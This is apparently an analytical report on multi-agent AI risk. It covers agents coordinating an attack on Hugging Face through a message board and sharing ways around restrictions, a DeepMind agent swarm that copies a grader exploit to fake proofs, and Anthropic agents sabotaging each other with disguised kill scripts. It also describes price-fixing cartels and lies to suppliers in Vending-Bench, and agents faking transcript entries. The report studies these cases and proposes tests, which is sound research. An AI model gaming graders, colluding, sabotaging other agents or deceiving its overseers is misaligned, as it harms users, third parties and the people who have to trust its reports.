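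The investigators also couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them, many of which were millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, using an estimated $400,000 of computing credits. Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had faked. The fakes that METR found were all small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

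Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so they contain almost no evidence about the tens of thousands of agents that never found it. This is the most serious gap for our question.

OpenAI could fill part of this gap, if it has kept the records, by comparing agents that ran before the board existed with later agents that had the same task, as different agents often did. If agents with impossible tasks were just as ready to attack outside companies before they could contact one another, the board mattered less than it appears to. The comparison would be rough, because agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat. Researchers would have to match agents by whether they had begun to cheat, as well as by task, model and budget.

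### Other agents that found one another

In early August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during a cybersecurity test. According to Anderson's summary of the findings, an agent pressured a volunteer who maintains open-source software to accept malicious code. Separately, copies of the model coordinated with agents from other test runs and used online accounts those agents had created. One agent could have pressured the volunteer without any help, so the attempted attack doesn't show an interaction effect. The coordination shows that the runs weren't as separate as the testers intended, which makes it harder to treat them as independent tests.

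An earlier case involved a much less harmful goal. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes 18,000 posts found on a German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In mid-June, while working on a task that involved looking things up online, the agents used the site to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. Researchers also told METR that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May.

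These cases, which involve models from two developers, make it unlikely that the agents in July found one another by a freak accident. But frequent contact doesn't necessarily mean frequent harm, and in each case we hear only about the agents that made contact, not those that kept to their tasks.

### One hundred mathematicians

Google DeepMind came closer to a controlled study. Its researchers set up a swarm of agents that were allowed to communicate and recorded it from the start. The Indian Express gives the publication date as 3 September 2026.

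The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Some statements were simple and others were unsolved problems. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof that passed the grader. The researchers told the agents to collaborate, forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect any attempt to cheat and give it no credit.

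After 57 minutes the swarm had solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a statement, which made a hard problem trivially true without changing its text. The grader accepted the result and the library published it. Other agents studied the false proofs and copied the method, and some passed it on by private message. In the next 27 minutes the swarm "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

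Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, reports how the agents divided:

| Group | Agents | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite their instructions |
| Converts | 5 | Followed the rules at first, then used the flaw |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use the flaw and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs |

The rules of the contest encouraged cheating, because the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else. An honest agent could spend most of an hour on a proof and then lose the problem to another agent's false proof. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent saw others cheat without consequences and decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

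The five converts are the best evidence here that contact with other agents changes behavior, since each first followed the rules and then broke them after seeing what others did. But they partly learned that nobody was enforcing the rules, which a lone agent could have discovered by submitting one false proof.

The apparent size of the interaction effect depends on how we measure harm. If we consider only whether any agent cheated, contact may have added nothing, because the first agent found the grader's flaw on its own. If we count the agents that cheated, sharing the flaw seems to have raised the number from one to 14, though some of the others might have found it independently. If we count false proofs, the first agent might have submitted all 34 itself, given enough time.

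Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to use it, so The Next Web goes too far in concluding that the instruction not to cheat "failed entirely". If the 62 unaware agents had found out and divided in the same proportions, about 23 more would have cheated (62 × 14/38) and about 39 would have refused. This estimate is rough because the agents that noticed first may not have been typical.

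The whistleblowers' efforts didn't stop the cheating. After losing a difficult problem, one worked out what had happened, warned three others, filed bug reports and stopped work in protest. Another confirmed that the flaw was real, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. Several proposed repairs to the grader, and so did some of the agents that had cheated, as Clark notes. But the agents couldn't remove a false proof or reopen a problem, and nobody was reading their complaints while the experiment ran.

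On the Hugging Face message board, resistance was much rarer. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered alerting people to the misconduct and found between three and six, none of which went through with it. Some saw no way to report anything. The DeepMind agents had a complaints channel, which may be part of the reason so many spoke up, but they also ran on a different model and had no restrictions on talking to one another. Researchers could easily test the channel's effect by running the same swarm with and without it.

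The DeepMind researchers think better grading wouldn't be enough, because agents will keep finding new flaws. They draw on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, and recommend graduated penalties for swarms and giving them some say in their own rules. They also argue that agents denied legitimate channels will build hidden ones, so it is better for developers to provide channels that people can monitor.

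OpenAI's incidents fit that argument, but the experiment doesn't test it, because every agent had access to the channels. That access let whistleblowers see the fraud, but it also let others learn how to commit it. The cheating exhausted the problem set in 27 minutes, so a person who read the board once a day would have been too late. A monitor would have had to watch continuously and be able to suspend the library at once.

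The Next Web reports that the behavior recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't unique to one swarm. But the contest had both a faulty grader and a race to submit first, and a swarm facing neither might have behaved differently.

### How easily ideas spread

The DeepMind agents copied something useful. A separate question is whether one agent can persuade another to adopt a goal that does nothing for its task. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that, once adopted, lead agents to pass them on.

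In their main experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues had six agents share a coding project for 30 turns each. They instructed one agent to hold a belief and spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. Some beliefs were mostly benign, such as devotion to the welfare of whales, and others were harmful, such as the view that AI should dominate people. To find persuasive wording, they had a language model write variations on the instructions over several generations and kept those that spread best. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end.

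The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign ideas spread more widely. In one run, a team of Haiku agents assigned to write code took up a whale conservation project. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass the message on. Agents without a task or identity of their own were more susceptible. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

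Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Anderson suggests another explanation for the weak effect: ideas bred in a laboratory may spread less well than those that would arise naturally in a swarm.

The small size of the teams also matters. Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the average number of people that each case infects. For agents, let *k* be the number of others that an infected agent reaches and *q* the chance that each of them adopts the idea. Then

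new infections per infected agent = *k* × *q*

An idea tends to spread if each infected agent converts more than one other on average, and to die out if it converts fewer. In a team of six, an infected agent reaches five others. If each of them has a 10% chance (*q*) of being converted, the average is 0.5 and the idea tends to die out. On a board with 1,200 readers, each infected agent would convert about 12 others even if *q* were only 1%. Developers would have to get *q* below about 0.08% to stop the spread there.

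The calculation treats agents as independent and assumes that they all read the message, so it exaggerates what would happen on a crowded board. But it shows why both sides can find support in this study. Training or warning individual agents lowers *q*, and in small teams that may be enough. *k* depends on how the agents are connected, so no test of a single agent can measure it.

Agents would be harder to warn about influence that neither side notices. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe work by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) on this possibility. That work builds on "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's tendencies from text that doesn't appear to express them. An infected agent could shift the dispositions of the agents it talks to in this way. Anderson thinks such influence would be much harder to filter or monitor.

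The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't seem to have needed much persuading, because most already aimed to get past the scorer and the board offered them a way to try. A warning about contagious ideas might not stop an agent from adopting a trick that helps with its task. In DeepMind's study, 14 agents cheated even though the instructions forbade it.

### Two readings and a test

Both cases can be read as many individual failures. The OpenAI agents were trying to cheat before they met, and nearly all of them had their own reasons for joining the attack. OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks and removed safeguards that would probably have blocked much of what they did. Any one agent could have fooled the grader in DeepMind's swarm. On this reading, the same weaknesses had more chances to appear in large groups, and the remedy is to build models that report an impossible task instead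 of cheating.

One could reply that this was a group failure because one agent thought of looking for Hugging Face credentials, another found them, and hundreds more joined in after the second agent shared a way in. Agents gave up their own chances to help others, and five of DeepMind's agents abandoned rules they had been following. Testing one of the OpenAI agents alone might well have revealed that it cheated, but wouldn't have shown that it would take orders from a stranger or sacrifice its own run.

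These readings are partly compatible. The records support the first as an explanation of why the agents wanted to cheat and the second as an explanation of how the cheating grew. The records don't show how many agents would have attacked a company on their own, or whether the others joined because of what they learned or because their peers were doing it.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving the same model the same tasks under three conditions, with a simulated company as the target. In the first, each agent works alone. In the second, it also works alone but receives a file containing the technical discoveries that a connected swarm had made, with no sign that other agents exist. In the third, the agents can communicate. The table shows how many agents we would expect to attack the company, depending on the main cause:

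| Condition | The agents' own dispositions | Shared information | Influence of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Many | Few | Few |
| Alone, with the file | Many | Many | Few |
| Connected | Many | Many | Many |

The results would also suggest where to intervene. If agents attacked as often alone as together, developers should concentrate on the model. If the file made the difference, controlling what agents can share, such as credentials and working exploits, would help. If only connected agents attacked in large numbers, developers would need to change how agents respond to one another or limit how many can interact. Researchers could repeat the experiment with solvable tasks, and separately with the usual safeguards on, to see how much the unsolvable tasks and missing safeguards contributed.

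Such an experiment would need many separate groups, because agents that influence one another aren't independent observations. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board are closer to one observation than to 1,200. If 10% of isolated groups and 50% of connected groups produced an attack, about 20 groups in each condition would usually be enough to detect the difference. The runs needn't be long, since DeepMind's swarm exhausted its problems in 85 minutes. Sixty groups of 100 would total 6,000 agents, fewer than OpenAI launched on ExploitGym in July.

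## Whether better training of single models is enough

If the agents' own dispositions caused most of the harm in 2026, developers could prevent most of it by training better models, and groups of newer models should already behave better than groups of older ones. Tests of successive models support this for some kinds of failure. Newer models are better at pooling information and ending conflicts, but they haven't become steadily less willing to form cartels.

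### Three agents rewriting one program

Anthropic based an experiment on behavior it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same Python server program in another language, but each was told to use a different one, so they couldn't all succeed. The copies didn't know about one another at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched the agents for four hours.

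Every model tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's user accounts, wrote scripts that kept finding and killing rival processes, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to label its Rust program as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised its kill script as a system health monitor.

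Anthropic classed an episode as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

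These results favour putting single-system safety first. Using a newer model was enough to make truces the normal outcome, even though nobody gave the Mythos 5 agents a mediator or a set of rules.

Anthropic nevertheless writes of an "orthogonality between prosociality and other capabilities", because the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace with them. A more capable agent can use force sooner and more effectively. Whether it holds back depends on something else, such as whether it considers what the other agents are trying to do. Anthropic attributes the endless escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their failure to consider this.

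"Orthogonality" seems too strong, since Mythos 5 did so much better than the older models. But the truce rate makes Mythos 5 look more restrained than it was. If an agent locks out its two rivals after 10 minutes and restores their access after 90, the episode counts as a truce, although two users' agents could do nothing for 80 minutes. Anyone who depends on the program would also want to know how often agents locked each other out or planted malware, however the episode ended.

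Some truces also left out the people who had given the agents conflicting instructions. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to decide which language ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught "metric shopping". It won, and the other two agents gave up what their users had asked for. This was better than malware, but the agents had settled a question that their users should have decided.

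The experiment doesn't show whether the agents were reacting to other agents in particular. Anthropic could test this by giving a lone agent an ordinary obstacle, such as a backup program that keeps restoring the Python version. If the agent attacked the program as aggressively as it attacked other agents, developers could find and correct the fault without testing agents in groups. Anthropic could also test groups of different models, since a truce needs every agent's agreement and two Mythos 5 agents might not reach one with an Opus 4.6 agent that never stops fighting.

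### Facts that never reach the group

Another Anthropic experiment tested agents that had no reason to fight. It used a "hidden profile", a task psychologists devised to study how groups share information. Suppose four agents have to choose between two houses. All four know three advantages of house A. House B has four advantages, each known to a different agent. Each agent therefore sees three advantages for A and one for B, although together they have enough information to see that B is better.

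Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices like this about hiring, investment and property. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model and counted how often most of the group voted for the better option. For comparison, it gave all the facts to one agent.

| | Chose the better option |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |
| Four Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
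| Four agents running on any other model tested | 17–36% |

If four agents voted at random, at least three would choose the better option in about 31% of episodes (5/16). Groups running on the other models therefore did about as well as chance or worse, even though each of those models could solve the problem nearly every time when given all the facts. A test of single agents would have shown almost no difference between Mythos 5 and the other models.

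The results still fit the claim that better models coordinate better. Anthropic reports that group performance rises with a model's intelligence, although even the best model left room for improvement. Human groups fail in the same way. They also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. An owner can sometimes avoid the problem by giving one agent all the facts, but not when the facts belong to different companies or there are too many for one agent to handle.

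To do well on these tasks, an agent has to trust a colleague who disagrees with everyone else. Anthropic also tested the opposite skill, noticing when a source is lying. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any scout might lie. It could identify the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

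Making a model generally more suspicious would help it with the lying scout but hurt it on the hidden profile, and making it more trusting would do the reverse. Mythos 5 did best on both, so a model can improve at both skills together. But Anthropic points out that people don't rely on judgment alone. Reputations discourage lying, and courts give less weight to witnesses who have something to gain. Agents have few institutions like these, and training a model doesn't create them.

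### Whether general ability carries over

A broader comparison of models is less encouraging. In *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 41 models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's LLaMA families, which anyone can run, to see whether models that got better at ordinary tasks also got better at dealing with others. Four of their seven benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. Two tested whether a model understood other people's beliefs and emotions, and one tested joint planning in coordination games.

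The table shows average accuracy for Qwen models of two sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

| | About 8 billion parameters, first to third generation | About 72 billion parameters, first generation to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 23% to 64% | 42% to 71% |
| Understanding others | 44% to 55% | 57% to 67% |

The scores for understanding others started higher and so had less room to rise, which makes it fairer to compare the share of errors removed. The newer models made about half as many errors as the older ones on ordinary tasks, but only 20% to 23% fewer on tests of understanding others.

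Joint planning improved least. Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters scored between 20% and 35% from the first generation to version 2.5, with little upward trend, and the LLaMA models were similar. Models that did well on ordinary tasks tended to plan better with others, but models with similar scores on them often differed widely in how well they planned together.

The planning benchmark had only 198 questions. At 30% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so a small improvement could easily go undetected. The models also answered questions about games instead of playing them with others.

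Hu and colleagues conclude that good single-agent abilities won't produce multi-agent ability as a by-product. Their data support this for the models they tested, but not for every later model. They saw no improvement like the jump from at most 36% to about 85% on Anthropic's hidden profiles. Anthropic's results don't show whether that jump came from greater general ability or from training for this kind of work. If it took special training, somebody had to treat coordination as a separate goal.

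These tests also measure ability more than willingness. An agent that understands its rivals perfectly may use that understanding to help them, cheat them or fix prices with them.

### Cartels that came and went

The longest public record of how willing successive models are to collude comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The instructions put heavy pressure on the agents, and one version, quoted in an online profile titled *Andon Labs*, included a threat to shut down the less profitable ones.

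Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with all three of its competitors in the Arena, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. The agents agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Opus 4.6 also falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. At the end of the year, it listed not paying refunds among its successes. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly.

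Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behavior. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the lying and the cartels then "disappeared".

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one run, its reasoning included whether anyone would report it for collusion, but it colluded anyway and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment in the simulation, whereas older Claude models had more often given ethical reasons.

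The change also cost money. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and paid honest ones about twice as much. At the highest reasoning setting, its average final balance was $2,992, against $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Some of this gap probably had nothing to do with honesty. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length on this setting that it kept having to condense its memory. At the lower High setting, the balances were $5,787 and $7,971, so Opus 4.8 finished 27% behind instead of 73%.

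Anthropic said it was working on training that would restore the business skills without the misconduct. Twelve days after the Opus 4.8 results, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that a newer Claude model had partly regressed. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never accepted one. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

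Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says the model invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and proposed or joined price-fixing schemes. At one point it recognised that such a scheme could violate the Sherman Act, but it later moved towards similar ones.

The Opus 4.8 results support putting single-system safety first. After Anthropic changed how it trained one model, the lying stopped and the cartels became rarer, even though the market stayed the same. The later results weaken that support because the behavior returned within two weeks, but they don't show whether Anthropic had brought back some of the old training.

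The same history shows why developers need tests with several agents. The single-player game can reveal some of the faults, such as cheating suppliers and customers, but not cartels, because the agent has no rivals to collude with. The Opus 4.8 system card discusses Vending-Bench 2, which has no rival sellers. Andon Labs' own account, published the same day, also covered the Arena and reported that the model still fixed prices.

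System cards contain some group tests, but most of these measure how well agents work together. Anderson acknowledges that the Opus 5 card includes basic tests of this kind, and the Opus 4.8 card already had a section on groups of agents searching and programming. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports finding no new concerning alignment properties. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, contrasts the Arena results with Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. The results and the claim could both be accurate, because a model can be honest in most situations and still lie when it has to compete for profit.

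It is less certain what these models would do in a real business. They often recognised that they were in a simulation, and Andon Labs found that Fable 5 used this to excuse its behaviour. But a company that tells an agent to maximise profit and gives it nobody to consult would create some of the same pressure.

### Trained to take orders

Competitive training may have taught Claude to treat other agents too harshly. OpenAI seems to have had nearly the opposite problem. It trains some agents as subagents, which carry out work for a coordinating agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was an important reason agents deferred to one another in the Hugging Face incident, where many accepted assignments from agents they had never dealt with.

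Subagent training is useful because a coordinator can't run a project if its workers ignore it. Deference becomes a problem when an agent treats any confident message from another agent as if it came from its coordinator. Anderson would worry less if subagent training explained most of the deference than if agents had learned a general strategy of joining groups. A developer can change one stage of training fairly easily, whereas a general strategy could emerge from many kinds of training.

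A small piece of evidence from outside OpenAI supports this. The Opus 4.8 system card includes results from Petri, a set of automated tests that simulate users and tools. Reviewers from the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute looked for serious attempts to undermine AI safety measures and found only one clear case, in which Opus 4.8 was following another AI system's instructions. One case proves little, but it suggests that problems may remain in how models respond to other AI systems, even after a developer has dealt with those that a model starts itself.

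Anderson expects developers to try other ways of training agents in groups, each with its own side effects:

| Training | What it is good for | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working as a subagent | Agents accept and finish assigned work | They abandon their own task when a group tells them to |
| Earning rewards for individual contributions | Agents have a reason to work hard | They take credit for others' work or hide their own |
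| Competing with other agents | Agents resist fraud and bargain well | They lie, threaten rivals and resist correction |

The case in the middle row can go wrong even when everyone wants the project to succeed. Suppose two agents produce work worth 14 if one shares a useful tool, and the developer gives each of them half the credit, so each earns 7. If the agent with the tool hides it, the work is worth only 10, but that agent gets 80% of the credit and earns 8, so it gains by making the project worse.

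Adding another model to detect bad behavior wouldn't necessarily solve these problems. As long as the behavior earns rewards, training can favor subtler versions that the detector misses. Andon Labs saw a possible sign of this in Fable 5, which lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to get it to. One speculative explanation is that the model had learned to avoid the behavior a monitor would most easily notice, regardless of how harmful that behavior was.

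### Stubborn agents and obedient ones

Developers want agents that ignore a stranger's order to attack a company but obey their owner's order to stop. Anderson worries that training the first behavior will weaken the second, because an agent that learns to resist outside pressure may also pursue its current goal more persistently.

No single level of obedience works well for an agent that can't tell its owner's messages from those of other agents. Suppose it receives 100 messages telling it to drop its task, 5 from its owner and 95 from other agents. If it obeys 80% of such messages, it will obey other agents 76 times. If it obeys only 10%, it will obey other agents about 10 times but will also ignore its owner nine times out of ten.

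The conflict mostly goes away if the agent can check who sent a message. An owner could sign instructions cryptographically, and developers could train agents to obey only signed orders to stop or change tasks. This combines training with a safeguard outside the model. Signing is less useful when another agent offers information instead of an order. In the hidden-profile test, the right decision depended on accepting facts from colleagues who had no authority.

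An agent also needs to know when to give way. In the program-rewriting experiment, an agent that never abandoned its user's instructions would have kept fighting, while one that dropped them too easily would have let its rivals decide what its user got. Stopping to ask the users would have avoided both problems, but an agent that stops too often isn't much use unsupervised. Anthropic calls autonomy "dual-use" for this reason.

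### Teaching cooperation without teaching collusion

A further objection to training agents to cooperate is that it will also make them better at colluding. Cooperation and collusion both require agents to work out what others want, find terms that everyone will accept and keep to them.

The two overlapped closely in one round of the Arena. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the round, in which GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

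The deception made economic sense because, as in the earlier pricing example with three sellers, a one-cent cut could win nearly all the buyers until the others responded. A developer might reasonably want to train a model not to break its word like this, but a more trustworthy Sol would have made the cartel more stable, and buyers would have kept paying $2.15.

The same goes for the 11 truces that Opus 5 broke across its runs, which TechRepublic compares with two for GPT and one for Kimi. A broken truce does harm in a war over shared code, but it can bring prices down in a market.

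Dafoe and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that greater cooperative skill would be good on the whole. Whether they are right depends on how often agents meet in situations where cooperation does harm, and on how much harm it does. In the payoff tables for the fishery and the two shops, successful cooperation was worth 2 to everyone together in the fishery and −1 in the shops, because buyers lost 3. Let *h* be the share of encounters that resemble the shops. Each additional success at cooperating is then worth, on average,

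2 × (1 − *h*) − 1 × *h* = 2 − 3*h*

The average is positive as long as *h* is below two-thirds, so with these payoffs more skill would usually help. But if the harmful encounters involve an AI monitor that covers for a dangerous system, and the harm is 100 instead of 1, the average is positive only if *h* is below about 2%. People who are optimistic about teaching cooperation may be thinking mostly of shared resources, while pessimists may be thinking mostly of monitors.

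The calculation assumes that training makes agents cooperate more in every situation. Training them to cooperate selectively would work better, and there is some hope that this is possible. In the five Arena runs with Fable 5, GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation to fix prices and still finished ahead of Fable 5. But those runs don't show whether GPT-5.5 would have made peace in the program-rewriting experiment, because a model that simply ignores other agents would also avoid cartels but would be bad at ending conflicts.

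Fable 5 had the opposite profile. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which explains some of its collusion, since an agent that sends more emails has more chances to propose a cartel. But it also tried to coordinate prices in a share of its emails more than double that of Opus 4.8, so something besides how much it emailed was making it collude.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered proposing it to a competitor under the name of "market stabilization". More training on which agreements harm outsiders might not have changed its behavior, because it could already identify this one as wrong. A developer would have to train the model to act on that judgment when rivals offer it a profitable deal. The developer could then test whether the model refuses the cartel in the Arena and still accepts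 the truce in the program-rewriting experiment.

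## How much attention coordination risk gets and what equal treatment would require

A developer has to run at least two agents together to find out whether a model will refuse to join a cartel and accept a truce. Anderson found that system cards contain almost no such tests. The few in Anthropic's recent cards mostly measure how well agents work together, which doesn't show whether they would fix prices or hide one another's mistakes.

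Coordination risk gets little attention when developers decide whether to release a model, though experts and academic researchers give it more.

### Where experts rank it

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to compare 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the 24 was "multi-agent risks", which covered conflict, collusion and failures that spread from agent to agent.

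For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49, and multi-agent risks weren't among them. Multi-agent risks also weren't in the top five when each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of experts chose.

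But the experts still gave multi-agent risks a 5% to 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. This range is inferred from their giving all 24 risks at least 5% and only five risks, none of them multi-agent, more than 10%. They gave 9% to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, a central worry of single-system safety, so they put multi-agent risks at most about four percentage points below misalignment.

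The comparison is rough because the experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so different people rated different risks. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. The average expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 areas, so claiming expertise in an area doesn't make someone a specialist in it. The experts also answered before the incidents of 2026.

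The categories also overlap, so an expert might reasonably count the harm from a swarm of agents breaking into a company under cyberattacks. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks", and thought that better transparency and controls on deployed systems would deal with much of the problem. If that is right, the ranking understates how much harm involves groups of agents, but work on other risks may already cover some of it. Another expert worried less about the first AGI suddenly taking off than about many systems coordinating faster than people could intervene.

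### More tests than the system cards suggest

Researchers have built a surprising number of tests for groups of agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* sorts 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 by the risks they mainly address, placing some in more than one category.

| Main subject | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 9 |
| Memory and stored information | 7 |
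| Autonomy and control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | 5 |
| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | 4 |
| Effects on the physical world and other systems | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

By this count, multi-agent risks are the best covered of the ten, but the count overstates how much we know. All nine benchmarks run agents in a sandbox with a limited set of tools, and none tests whether one agent's error cascades through a group. Only two of the nine had gone through peer review by early 2026.

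At least five benchmarks also start with an attacker or with agents set up to misbehave. PsySafe, for example, gives some agents dark personality traits, and BAD-ACTS puts a compromised agent inside the group. These benchmarks help developers who expect sabotage, but they are less useful for studying what ordinary agents do to one another. MAGPIE is better for that because its agents must decide how much private information to share in order to finish a joint task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed up to 50.7% of the sensitive information despite instructions not to, and manipulated others in 38.2% of cases.

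Single-system testing also has gaps. No benchmark focuses on robustness, which single-system safety is supposed to include. No benchmark tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses its memory, which every long-running agent has to do.

The existing single-agent tests don't agree well either. The taxonomy paper compares how four of them rank 12 models, using Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when there is no agreement among the rankings and 1 when they are identical. *W* was 0.10, low enough to be due to chance. Someone who wants to make single systems safe first could fairly argue that researchers don't yet know how to measure whether one system is safe.

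Research papers are harder to count, because work on groups of agents is spread over several fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) measured how well two of these fields, AI ethics and AI safety, are connected. It covered 3,555 papers, half from AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined that field's ideas with its own. In total, 59 papers (1.7%) did enough of both to count as "critical bridging", while 95.4% showed no real engagement with the other field.

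Collusion could easily fall into this gap, because it usually harms people other than the colluding agents. Safety researchers mostly study the systems, while ethics researchers have more often studied the people that algorithms affect. A good study of agents that set rents would need to study both. But the 1.7% doesn't measure how many papers deal with coordination risk, and the collection would miss much of the research on pricing, which economists publish elsewhere.

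### A paired test, step by step

Adding a proper comparison group to the nine existing sandboxed benchmarks would probably be more useful than building a tenth. SafeAgents, a benchmark with such a comparison, ran a set of attacks involving dangerous code against both a single agent and a group under a central coordinator. The attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against the single agent and 83.7% against the group.

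That looks like an interaction effect of 21 percentage points, but a group also gives an attacker more agents to try. Suppose an attack succeeds if at least one agent gives in. If two isolated agents each gave in 62.5% of the time, independently, 1 − 0.375² = 86% of attacks would succeed, slightly more than succeeded against the group. If both always gave in to the same attacks, 62.5% would succeed. With two agents, the interaction effect could therefore be anything from about −2 to +21 points, depending on how often copies fail together. Measuring it requires running the isolated copies.

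A developer could do this with an ordinary office task. Suppose 20 agents handle refund requests for a retailer, and any refund above $500 needs a person's approval. The developer decides in advance that a group fails if any of its agents pays a large refund without approval during an eight-hour shift. It then runs each group under two conditions:

1. **Isolated.** Each agent works in its own copy of the refund system and can't see or contact the others. The developer assigns the agents to groups of 20 before the run, so that it can't choose convenient groupings afterwards.
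2. **Connected.** The agents share one refund system and a message board. Each has the same model, instructions, requests and computing budget as its isolated counterpart.

With 100 groups in each condition, the results might look like this:

| | Isolated | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that broke the rule | 13 of 2,000 | 95 of 2,000 |
| Groups that failed | 12 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

A tester who looked only at single agents would see a failure rate of 0.65% and might well approve the model. The paired test shows that 12% of groups would fail even without contact, and that contact adds 18 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is about 7 to 29 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

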